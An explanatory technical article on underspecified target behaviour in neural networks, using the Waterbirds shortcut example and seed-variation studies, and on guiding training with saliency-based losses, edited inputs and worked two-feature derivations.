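# Guiding neural networks with hints and saliency signals when the target behaviour is underspecified

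## What does it mean for target behaviour to be underspecified?

A neural network learns from examples, which often fit more than one task. The *intended behaviour*, or target, is what the developers want the network to do, including on inputs unlike any in the training data. The target is *underspecified* when many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Developers can add a *guidance signal* to the correct answers to steer training towards one of these models. For example, a radiologist might outline the lesion that justifies a diagnosis, a mathematics problem might come with the first lines of its solution, or a program learning a game might earn points for progress as well as for winning.

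The Waterbirds dataset is a widely used example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background therefore gets 95% of the training images right.

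Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the *training loss*, a number that is high when the answers on the training images are wrong and close to zero when they are right and confident. *Generalisation* is the network's performance on images outside the training set. Developers usually measure it on held-out images from the same source, but this doesn't reveal whether the network relies on the background, because water still goes with waterbirds in those images. The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended behaviour. Exposing the shortcut requires a *shifted test*, in which it no longer predicts the label. Sagawa and colleagues built one by placing half of each kind of bird on each background. They scored the four combinations of bird and background separately and reported the lowest score, the *worst-group accuracy*.

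After training, a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average (with the four groups weighted as in training) and 60.0% on the worst group. This is probably because a network with far more weights than examples can memorise a few dozen exceptions, which does not help it classify new waterbirds on land.

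The 60% figure also depends on how the network is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the images, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, they were 95.7% and 21.3%. So routine training choices moved the average by less than four points and the worst group by more than fifty. Training the same architecture on the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, again for a single pass, gave 86.0% on the worst group and 93.2% on average. That method requires a background label for every training image, so somebody has to identify the shortcut beforehand.

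Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made the problem harder by removing the exceptions, so that background and label agreed in every training image. Standard training then scored 7.0% on the worst group, where random guessing would score 50%. A score that far below chance means that the network had learned to classify consistently by background, a rule that fit every training image.

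### The set of models that fit

Write $P$ for the distribution that the training data come from, $\ell$ for the loss on one example and $\mathcal{F}$ for all the functions that the network can represent. The *risk* of a model $f$ is its expected loss on fresh examples from the training distribution:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

The models that fit about as well as possible form the set

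$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The target is underspecified when this set contains models that behave differently on inputs the developers care about. Lee and colleagues use a slightly different condition, $R_P(f) \le \varepsilon$, which comes to the same thing when the best attainable risk is zero. Statisticians know close relatives of this set as Rashomon sets.

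The training loss and the score on ordinary held-out data both estimate $R_P$, so neither can separate two members of $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ by more than the tolerance, however many examples go into the estimate. More data would reduce the ambiguity in the original version of Waterbirds, but not in the version with the exceptions deleted. In that version, the bird classifier and the background classifier both belong to the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. In the original, the background classifier has an error rate of 5%, so a small enough tolerance excludes it. The ambiguity there comes partly from having only 56 exceptions, and a much larger dataset would contain too many to memorise comfortably.

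Underspecification also occurs in models other than neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a textbook model of an epidemic, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everybody is still susceptible and cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Case counts from those weeks therefore determine only that difference, not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of $D$ at which fitting started.

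D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a similar problem they call structural failure, in which a shortcut lowers the risk and the intended model falls outside $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks. A classifier that uses the ink can therefore beat any classifier that uses only the skin. In an underspecified problem, the intended model is inside $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$, but nothing in training selects it over the other members. Guiding training from one member to another therefore raises ordinary risk by at most $\varepsilon$, whereas guiding it away from the ink lowers the score on the ordinary test.

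Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, propose measuring the ambiguity in a problem as a ratio of two volumes. The numerator is the volume of the largest set of models that all have low training and validation risk and that differ pairwise in their predictions on nearly every input from outside the training distribution. The denominator is the volume of all models that the architecture allows. The idea is sound, but the definition is too strict to take literally because their setting has only two classes, so three models can never all disagree on the same input. In practice, they count how many models they can train under a softer requirement of independence.

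The missing information depends on the task. Recognising birds in unusual places requires using shape rather than background texture, while for traffic signs or medical images it may be sensible to prefer colour or texture. No general rule about images determines which features a model should use, so someone who knows the task has to supply that knowledge.

### Identical training, different seeds

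D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 how much of a model's behaviour ordinary tests do not determine. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The networks' accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so they were interchangeable by the usual standard.

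The team then gave the networks *stress tests*, each checking a specific kind of behaviour that the ordinary test does not. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on the ordinary test. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points for images with altered brightness, and about twice the ordinary figure for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. A network's rank on the ordinary test gave little indication of its rank on the corrupted images. Larger models with much more pretraining, which scored 86.2% on ImageNet, showed the same pattern.

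All 50 networks did badly on pixelated images, and the 56-point drop was much larger than the differences between them. Changing the seed reveals only those differences and cannot expose a flaw that every run shares, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator. Lee and colleagues found the same limitation on a toy problem with three input features. Separately trained networks all settled on a roughly equal mix of the three, although quite different solutions fitted just as well.

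A second experiment comes closer to the Waterbirds case because it involves a possible shortcut, which pixelation is not. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences in which the grammar settles the answer but a stereotype about occupations might interfere, and measured how closely each model's choices tracked the real share of women in each occupation. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models had picked up much more of the stereotype than others. It was almost unrelated to test accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a model did not need the stereotype to be accurate.

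The networks in this early statement of the problem are small by present standards, and the evidence for newer language models is less direct. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how much the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds differed during training. The predictions first converge, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again. Larger models complete this second convergence faster, and the smaller ones never complete it. Scale thus seems to reduce the influence of the seed, though less for rare words and content words than for common ones. But the measure is an average over tokens, so it may hide differences between models, as averages did for D'Amour's 50 networks.

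Agreement between attempts can even mislead the user. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines coding models that receive an ambiguous task description, so the gap is in the prompt rather than the training data. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the ten programs a model wrote for the same ambiguous task were indistinguishable in what they computed for 50.3% to 73.0% of such tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. The models often missed the intended reading, and when all ten attempts agree, the user cannot tell from them that another reading existed. Neither study repeats the stress tests of 2020 on a current large model, but they suggest that newer models can be more consistent without being closer to the target.

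### Three ways to add information

If the labels cannot single out the intended model, other information must do so. A *signal about where to look* marks the part of an input that properly supports the answer, called the *rationale*. For Waterbirds, the rationale could be the outline of the bird. These outlines already exist because Sagawa and colleagues needed them to cut the birds out of the original photos.

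A *hint* is information about the solution that a model receives during training but won't have when people use it. For example, if a language model never solves a certain hard problem, its training prompt might include the opening steps of a correct solution, so that it sometimes succeeds and training has successes to reinforce.

An *extra reward* is used in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. If the only reward is at the exit of a long maze, random attempts may never reach it, so developers may add a small reward for every step that brings the program closer to the exit.

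Where-to-look signals need one more ingredient. An outline of the bird is of no use to training unless there is some measure of which pixels the network depends on. A *saliency map*, also called an attribution, is such a measure: it assigns each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part affects the output. The simplest version uses the *input gradient*. Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for "waterbird" on an image with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The input gradient is the list of derivatives

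$$\nabla_x s(x) = \left( \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_d} \right),$$

and the size of each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Computing a saliency map takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the image through the layers, produces the score and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the score back through each layer to the pixels. Training uses the same backward pass, but takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights and then updates the weights, which stay fixed for a saliency map. The sizes of the pixel derivatives, arranged in the shape of the image, form a picture that is bright where the score is sensitive to changes in the pixels.

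As a simplified example, suppose the score is $s = 2b + 0.1w$, where $b$ summarises the bird and $w$ the water. The gradient is $(2, 0.1)$, so the map is bright on the bird. A background classifier might have $s = 0.1b + 2w$ and a map that is bright on the water. Both classify a gull on the sea as "waterbird", so the label gives no reason to prefer either, but their maps differ. Lee and colleagues produced a real case using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. They trained two classifiers to disagree on other data, but both gave the same answer for one of these images. Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of map that uses gradients at a late layer of the network, lit up the digit for one classifier and the vehicle for the other. Anybody who knew that the classifier should use the vehicle could choose between them from that single image.

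A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, however. The S-shaped function $s = 1/(1+e^{-10x})$, for example, has a derivative of about 0.00000002 at $x = 2$. A gradient saliency map would be almost black there, even though the output depends only on $x$.

### The general objective

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, survey methods that train a network on its own saliency maps and find a common form in them. Leaving out an optional term for general preferences, such as a preference for maps with few bright spots, the training problem is

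$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{guide}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_{\text{task}}$ for the ordinary loss on the labels. The *guidance loss* $L_{\text{guide}}$ penalises departures from the guidance, such as large input gradients outside the outline of the bird. The *guidance weight* $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the guidance has no effect, and at very large values the network can satisfy the guidance while fitting the labels poorly.

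Extra rewards take the same form with the sign reversed, so the program maximises the task reward plus $\lambda$ times the added reward. Hints fit this form less well, because a hint changes the input on which the developers compute the task loss, and there may be no separate penalty for $\lambda$ to multiply.

A comparison of two finished models shows what the formula can accomplish. Call the bird classifier $f_b$ and the background classifier $f_w$. The bird classifier has the lower total exactly when

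$$\lambda \, [L_{\text{guide}}(f_w) - L_{\text{guide}}(f_b)] > L_{\text{task}}(f_b) - L_{\text{task}}(f_w).$$

In Waterbirds without the exceptions, both classifiers can fit the labels, so the right-hand side is about zero. Good outlines make the bracket positive, so any positive $\lambda$ is enough in theory, though gradient descent may not find the better model. With the ink marks, the right-hand side is above zero, so $\lambda$ has to exceed a threshold and the ordinary test score has to fall. If the guidance favours the background, the bracket is negative and raising $\lambda$ makes things worse.

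### Following the guidance and having good guidance

That last case is easy to overlook because a falling guidance loss looks like success. Whether the model follows the guidance is a separate question from whether the guidance points to the intended behaviour. The second question concerns the *accuracy of guidance*, and we cannot answer it by examining the trained network.

Annotators might save time by drawing a rectangle around each bird instead of tracing it. Around a swimming duck, much of the rectangle is water, so a network can keep all its sensitivity inside the rectangle, reach a guidance loss of nearly zero and still classify by the water. Another network might be trained with perfect outlines but a $\lambda$ so small that they have almost no effect. Both networks may get the same poor worst-group accuracy on the shifted test, but the first needs better annotations and the second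 needs a larger $\lambda$. A developer who mistakes the first case for the second will raise $\lambda$ and gain nothing, because the guidance loss is already nearly zero.

Common measures of success mostly concern the first question. Gao and colleagues divide them into measures of what is also called *fidelity*, which check whether a saliency map matches what the model depends on, and measures of *plausibility*, which check whether the map agrees with the rationale that people marked. A network trained on the rectangles could do well on both, since it does depend on pixels inside them. Gao and colleagues list annotators who miss important parts or include irrelevant ones among the main difficulties of the field. But scoring a map by its agreement with the annotation means treating the annotation as correct.

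The balanced test set settles the second question for Waterbirds. It exists only because Sagawa and colleagues assembled the images themselves and could put any bird on any background. A hospital cannot as easily produce images of the same patient with and without ink on the skin.

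## How does a saliency signal change what a network learns?

A rationale affects training only through a guidance loss, which turns it into a number that gradient descent can lower. Developers can do this in two main ways. They can compute the network's saliency map during training and penalise any mismatch with the rationale, or they can use the rationale to edit the input, for example by blanking out the background of a photograph, and train the network on the edited copy.

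### Penalising gradients outside the rationale

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the loss that much of the later work builds on. Number the training examples $n$, the input features $d$ (pixels, for an image) and the classes $k$. Let $m_{nd}$ be 1 if an annotator marks feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Write $\hat y_{nk}$ for the network's probability of class $k$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

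$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first sum is the ordinary task loss, and the last is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The middle sum is the guidance loss, which adds up the squared derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the marked features. For Waterbirds, $m$ would be 1 on every pixel outside the bird's outline. The two toy classifiers have scores $2b + 0.1w$ and $0.1b + 2w$, where $b$ summarises the bird and $w$ the water. Both fit the labels, but if we simplify the arithmetic by using the derivative of the score instead of the log-probabilities, the penalty is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for the bird classifier and $2^2 = 4$ for the background classifier.

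Taking the logarithm keeps the penalty from fading when the network is confident. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $s$ the score that the logistic function turns into $p$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $x_d$ is $p(1-p)\,\partial s/\partial x_d$, which almost vanishes once the network is confident (at $p = 0.99$ the factor is 0.0099). A penalty on it would fade on images the network already fits, and the network could lower it just by becoming more confident. The derivative of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)\,\partial s/\partial x_d$, and at $p = 0.99$ that factor is $-0.98$. This derivative vanishes at $p = 0.5$, where the network is undecided. Ross and colleagues report that the log version performed best in practice.

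The method shrinks gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarging those on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and far from the boundary between classes it should often be small. It also keeps the marked features in the input and penalises their use softly, since human marks may be imprecise. If $m$ is 0 everywhere for an example, the guidance loss is zero for that example, so developers can annotate only part of a dataset. If $m$ is 1 everywhere, the loss becomes a general penalty on input gradients, which Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 can improve generalisation. Some of the benefit of guidance might therefore come from smaller gradients in general rather than from which features are marked.

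### Experiments with planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Their simplest dataset consists of 5-by-5 images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels are the same colour and the three top-middle pixels are all different colours. In the other class, neither is true, so either rule alone classifies every image. Without guidance, the network learned the corner rule on every restart. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-middle rule instead, and at intermediate values of $\lambda$ it used a mixture of the two. They had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, to switch the rule. Fifty were enough when every small batch of training data included some marked examples.

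The choice of which pixels to mark affected how much data the network needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking the corners as irrelevant, which pushes the network towards the top-middle rule, lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that this rule is harder to learn because its three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only four. Steering a network away from an easy feature may therefore require more examples as well as good marks.

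The second dataset, Decoy MNIST, adds a 4-by-4 grey square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the shade alone identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. An unguided network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant matched the 96% that the same architecture reaches on the original digits.

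The third dataset joins four measurements of flowers to 30 measurements of tumours in each of 100 rows, and both sets predict the label. Average accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, and fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. When they trained the network with a penalty on the flower measurements, removing those measurements made almost no difference to accuracy.

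These results show that the penalty can change which rule a network learns, but the conditions were favourable. The networks were tiny, and the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they could mark them without error. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several guidance losses on a larger image classifier, and guidance made little difference when the training data contained no shortcut to correct, or only a weak one.

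The usual way to choose $\lambda$, trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data, fails when those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the task loss and the guidance loss are of similar size, which in most of their experiments meant $\lambda = 1000$. Changing $\lambda$ by a factor of ten from this value made little difference on the shifted test, but at much larger values the network did no better than guessing.

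### Why the update needs second derivatives

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The guidance loss already contains a derivative, $g_d = \partial s/\partial x_d$, so differentiating it with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\, g_d^2 = 2\, g_d\, \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial x_d}.$$

The last factor is a mixed second derivative, taken with respect to pixel $d$ and weight $i$. It measures how fast the sensitivity to pixel $d$ changes as weight $i$ changes. The software runs the image through the network, then computes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, recording both calculations. It computes the guidance loss from the resulting map and differentiates that loss with respect to the weights through both recorded calculations. This takes more time and memory than ordinary training,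 but standard software can do it automatically.

In a chain of two weights, $s = \theta_1\theta_2 x$, the gradient is $g = \theta_1\theta_2$, and the derivative of the penalty $g^2$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is $2\theta_1\theta_2^2$. Each step therefore shrinks both weights on the path from the pixel to the score. Early weights may serve only the marked pixel, but later ones usually serve the relevant pixels too, so the penalty also weakens those connections until the task loss counteracts it. A network can reduce the gradients at the marked pixels by reducing them everywhere, a side effect that Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) observed in practice in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*.

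*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) proposes a remedy for networks that take graphs (sets of nodes joined by links) as input. The remedy is to penalise the gradient on irrelevant nodes as a share of the gradient on all nodes. Halving every gradient doesn't change this share, so the network can lower it only by shifting its sensitivity from irrelevant nodes to relevant ones.

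### Making the relevant parts matter more

A penalty on irrelevant parts of an image cannot help when the shortcut lies outside the image. In visual question answering, a network receives a photograph and a question about it. Wu and Mooney (2019) note in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of the training questions that begin with "what sport". If a network answers from the wording alone, its gradients are zero over the whole photograph, so the penalty is already zero. The guidance has to increase the network's dependence on the relevant regions.

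HINT, a method that Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, developed for this problem, compares rankings. (Despite the name, it uses a saliency signal and adds no information to the input.) The people who supplied the signal saw a blurred photograph and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. An object detector divides the photograph into regions, and each region gets a human score between 0 and 1 that depends on how densely people sharpened inside it compared with outside. The network's own score for region $r$ is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region:

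$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o_{\text{correct}}}{\partial P_{r,i}}.$$

Human and network scores have different scales, so the loss uses only their order. It finds every pair in which people rank region $r$ above region $r'$ but the network ranks them the other way round, and adds up the gaps:

$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r)\ \text{misordered}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| .$$

Suppose people rank regions A, B and C in that order and the network's scores for them are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. A should score higher than both B and C, so the loss adds the two gaps, $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, and a training step raises the score for A while lowering the other two. Selvaraju and colleagues add this loss to ten times the task loss, which is equivalent to a guidance weight of $\lambda = 0.1$.

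The network's *attention weights* set how much of each region's description passes to the later layers. Applying the ranking loss to these weights made them resemble the human maps, but the network relied on the wording of the question as much as before. The weights affect only what the later layers receive, and those layers can ignore it. The gradient of the answer runs through all the layers, so it also reflects how they use a region.

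The ranking loss doesn't force the network to use the photograph. It only corrects the order of the network's existing sensitivities, so if every $\alpha_r$ is zero, there are no gaps to penalise.

Wu and Mooney's method, SCR, compares answers as well as regions. Asked what a man is eating, their baseline network answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the region that most influenced this answer contained a banana. Raising the importance of that region for the correct answer might not help if it supports the wrong answer just as strongly. Let $S(a,i)$ be the summed derivative of the probability of answer $a$ with respect to the description of object $i$, let $a^*$ be the correct answer and let $I$ be a set of up to six objects that probably includes the relevant one. The first part of the loss is

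$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i\in I}\sum_{j\notin I}\max\big(0,\; S(a^*,j) - S(a^*,i)\big).$$

It is zero as soon as one object in $I$ matters at least as much to the correct answer as every object outside $I$. The minimum allows the set to contain irrelevant objects, so Wu and Mooney could build it from human attention maps, from written explanations or simply from the nouns in the question and answer. The second part takes the object $i^*$ that achieves the minimum and the set $B$ of up to five wrong answers that the network currently rates above the correct one:

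$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\,\big[S(a,i^*) - S(a^*,i^*)\big].$$

The weight $w(a)$ is larger for wrong answers whose meaning is further from the correct one. Lowering this loss makes the banana count more for "banana" than for "hot dog", and the loss drops to zero once the correct answer ranks first. Unlike the ranking losses, it can raise a sensitivity that starts at zero. Both HINT and SCR raised accuracy when answer frequencies differed between training and test, but *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found similar gains from random regions.

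For text, Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, also guide training with relevant parts, arguing that hardly any word is certain to be irrelevant. Their loss adds up the derivatives over the numbers that represent each word and penalises a marked word only if the total $G_i$ is negative:

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_i \max(0, -Z_i G_i),$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for a marked word and 0 otherwise. On a task of detecting whether a sentence mentions an event, the share of marked words with a positive total rose from 61.6% to 99.3% and accuracy from 74.4% to 76.9%. Removing the marked words reduced the rate of correctly detected events by 40.9%, compared with 32.6% for the unguided network, so dependence on them had grown. The demand is still modest, because a tiny positive gradient satisfies it and other words carry no penalty at all.

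The most direct approach compares the whole map with the whole rationale. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, use the cosine of the angle between the two, treated as vectors. If $e$ is the rationale and $\tilde e$ the network's map, we can write the quantity to minimise as

$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{e\cdot \tilde e}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert \tilde e\rVert}.$$

The cosine ignores overall scale, so shrinking the network's saliency map does not reduce the loss. It does depend on the map's proportions, so marking a bird uniformly trains the network to treat every pixel of the bird as equally important, even though a correct classifier might need only the beak and feet. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) describes a related loss that penalises the use of regions people did not mark, and applies it to fake faces, attacks on iris scanners and chest X-rays.

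### Editing the input

Developers can avoid saliency maps and second derivatives by showing the network edited inputs. Let $x_e$ be a copy of the input that keeps the rationale and replaces everything else with a filler, and let $x_u$ be a copy that replaces the rationale and keeps everything else. Ying and colleagues combine their alignment loss with two losses on these copies:

$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\log f_y(x_e), \qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\Vert\, f(x_u)\big).$$

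The *sufficiency* loss is the ordinary loss for the correct label $y$, computed on the rationale alone. The *uncertainty* loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the network's probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$ when the rationale is missing. For Waterbirds, the sufficiency loss trains the network to classify a bird against a blank background, and the uncertainty loss trains it to give each label a probability of one half when the photograph shows a lake and no bird.

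Each loss rules out some shortcuts and leaves others. A network could classify by the water when there is any and by the bird otherwise. It would fit both the original photographs and the birds on blank backgrounds, so the sufficiency loss alone would not rule it out. The uncertainty loss would, because the network would make a confident prediction for an empty lake. But a network that uses the water only when a bird is also present would satisfy both losses, because when bird and background always agree in the training data, none of these copies shows a waterbird on land.

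Heo and colleagues address this by changing the irrelevant features instead of removing them. They add the loss

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),\,y\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a change of at most $\kappa$ in each feature and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so that only the features marked in $m$ change. The network has to give the correct answer under the worst such change. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it by averaging over random changes, by searching for a damaging change with gradient ascent, or by calculating guaranteed bounds on the output. Whether this covers a realistic switch from lake to forest depends on $\kappa$. The filler for blanked-out parts requires a similar judgement. Ying and colleagues tried several and settled on setting every number that describes a hidden region to $-1$.

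### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights is simple enough to solve completely. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let both input features equal the label throughout training, so $x_1 = x_2 = y$. The first feature is the intended one and the second is a shortcut. The model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its sign gives the predicted label. Since $y^2 = 1$, the squared loss is the same for every training example:

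$$\big(y - w_1 y - w_2 y\big)^2 = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 .$$

Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly, including $(1, 0)$, which uses only the intended feature, and $(0, 1)$, which uses only the shortcut. Gradient descent from $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ stops at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because both weights receive identical updates. If $x_2$ then becomes $-y$, the output is $(w_1 - w_2)y$, which is zero for these weights and so gives no information about $y$.

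The input gradient of this model is $(w_1, w_2)$, so penalising the gradient of a feature means penalising its squared weight. Suppose an annotator marks one feature of each example as irrelevant. In a fraction $q$ of examples, the mark is wrong and falls on $x_1$. In the rest, it correctly falls on $x_2$. The average loss is

$$L = (1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \lambda\big[(1-q)\,w_2^2 + q\,w_1^2\big].$$

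At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to both weights are zero:

$$1 - w_1 - w_2 = \lambda q\, w_1, \qquad 1 - w_1 - w_2 = \lambda(1-q)\, w_2 .$$

The left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides must be too, and $\lambda$ cancels:

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{1-q}{q} \qquad \text{for every } \lambda > 0 \text{ and } 0 < q < 1.$$

Solving for the weights themselves gives

$$w_1 = \frac{1-q}{1+\lambda q(1-q)}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{q}{1+\lambda q(1-q)} .$$

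These formulas also cover perfect marks ($q = 0$), which give $(1, 0)$, and entirely wrong marks ($q = 1$), which give $(0, 1)$. When $x_2$ reverses, the output for an example with $y = +1$ is

$$w_1 - w_2 = \frac{1-2q}{1+\lambda q(1-q)} .$$

The model therefore gets every reversed example right if $q$ is below one half and gets them all wrong if $q$ is above it. The numbers for $\lambda = 1$ are as follows.

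| Share of wrong marks, $q$ | $w_1$ (intended) | $w_2$ (shortcut) | Output for $y=+1$ when $x_2$ reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |

A larger $\lambda$ cannot compensate for wrong marks. At $q = 0.1$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 shrinks $w_1$ to 0.09 and $w_2$ to 0.01, so the model fits the training labels worse, but $w_1$ is still nine times as large as $w_2$.

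At $q = \tfrac12$, the penalty becomes $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is plain weight shrinkage. Both weights equal $2/(4+\lambda)$, and the marks give no information about which feature to use. Marking one of the two features at random has this effect on average, and so does marking both in every example, apart from a factor of two in $\lambda$. The guidance still changes the model, so a developer who compared the result only with an unguided model might conclude that the marks were useful.

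The result "for every $\lambda > 0$" describes only the minimum, not how training gets there. The loss has a curvature of about 4 in the direction that changes $w_1 + w_2$, but only about $\lambda$ in the direction that trades one weight for the other. With $\lambda = 0.01$, gradient descent therefore fits the labels roughly 400 times faster than it shifts weight from one feature to the other. If training stops when the task loss is low, weak guidance may have had almost no effect.

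The size of $\lambda$ also matters once the intended feature is a worse predictor than the shortcut. Suppose $x_1$ equals $y$ plus random noise with variance $\nu$, while $x_2$ still equals $y$ exactly. The noise adds $\nu w_1^2$ to the average loss, and the same steps give

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\lambda(1-q)}{\nu + \lambda q} .$$

The intended feature now has the larger weight only if $\lambda(1-2q)$ exceeds $\nu$. That requires $\lambda > \nu$ when all the marks are correct, and $\lambda > 5\nu$ when 40% of them are wrong. As $\lambda$ grows, the ratio approaches the earlier limit of $(1-q)/q$ but never passes it.

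In this model, losses on edited inputs act much like the gradient penalty. If we set $x_1$ to zero and require an output of zero, the squared error is $w_2^2$, which is the same penalty. Adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $x_2$ raises the expected loss by $\sigma^2w_2^2$, which is equivalent to a gradient penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. Training on one feature with the other set to zero gives different weights but the same threshold of one half for wrong marks.

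### Guidance from the network's own map

Rationales cost human effort, so it would be convenient if the network's own saliency map could replace them. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, developed a method that uses no rationale. At each training step, they compute the input gradient for every example, sort the features by it and replace a fixed share of the features, those with the lowest values, to produce an altered input $\tilde x$. The loss is

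$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde x)\big),$$

so the network has to give nearly the same probabilities with and without the features it depended on least. In images, random values replaced half of the pixels. In text, 60% to 80% of the words gave way to copies of the preceding important word. The gradient serves only to choose what to replace, so this method needs no second derivatives. It still makes training slower: an epoch (one pass through the data) on a set of small photographs took 75 seconds instead of 24.

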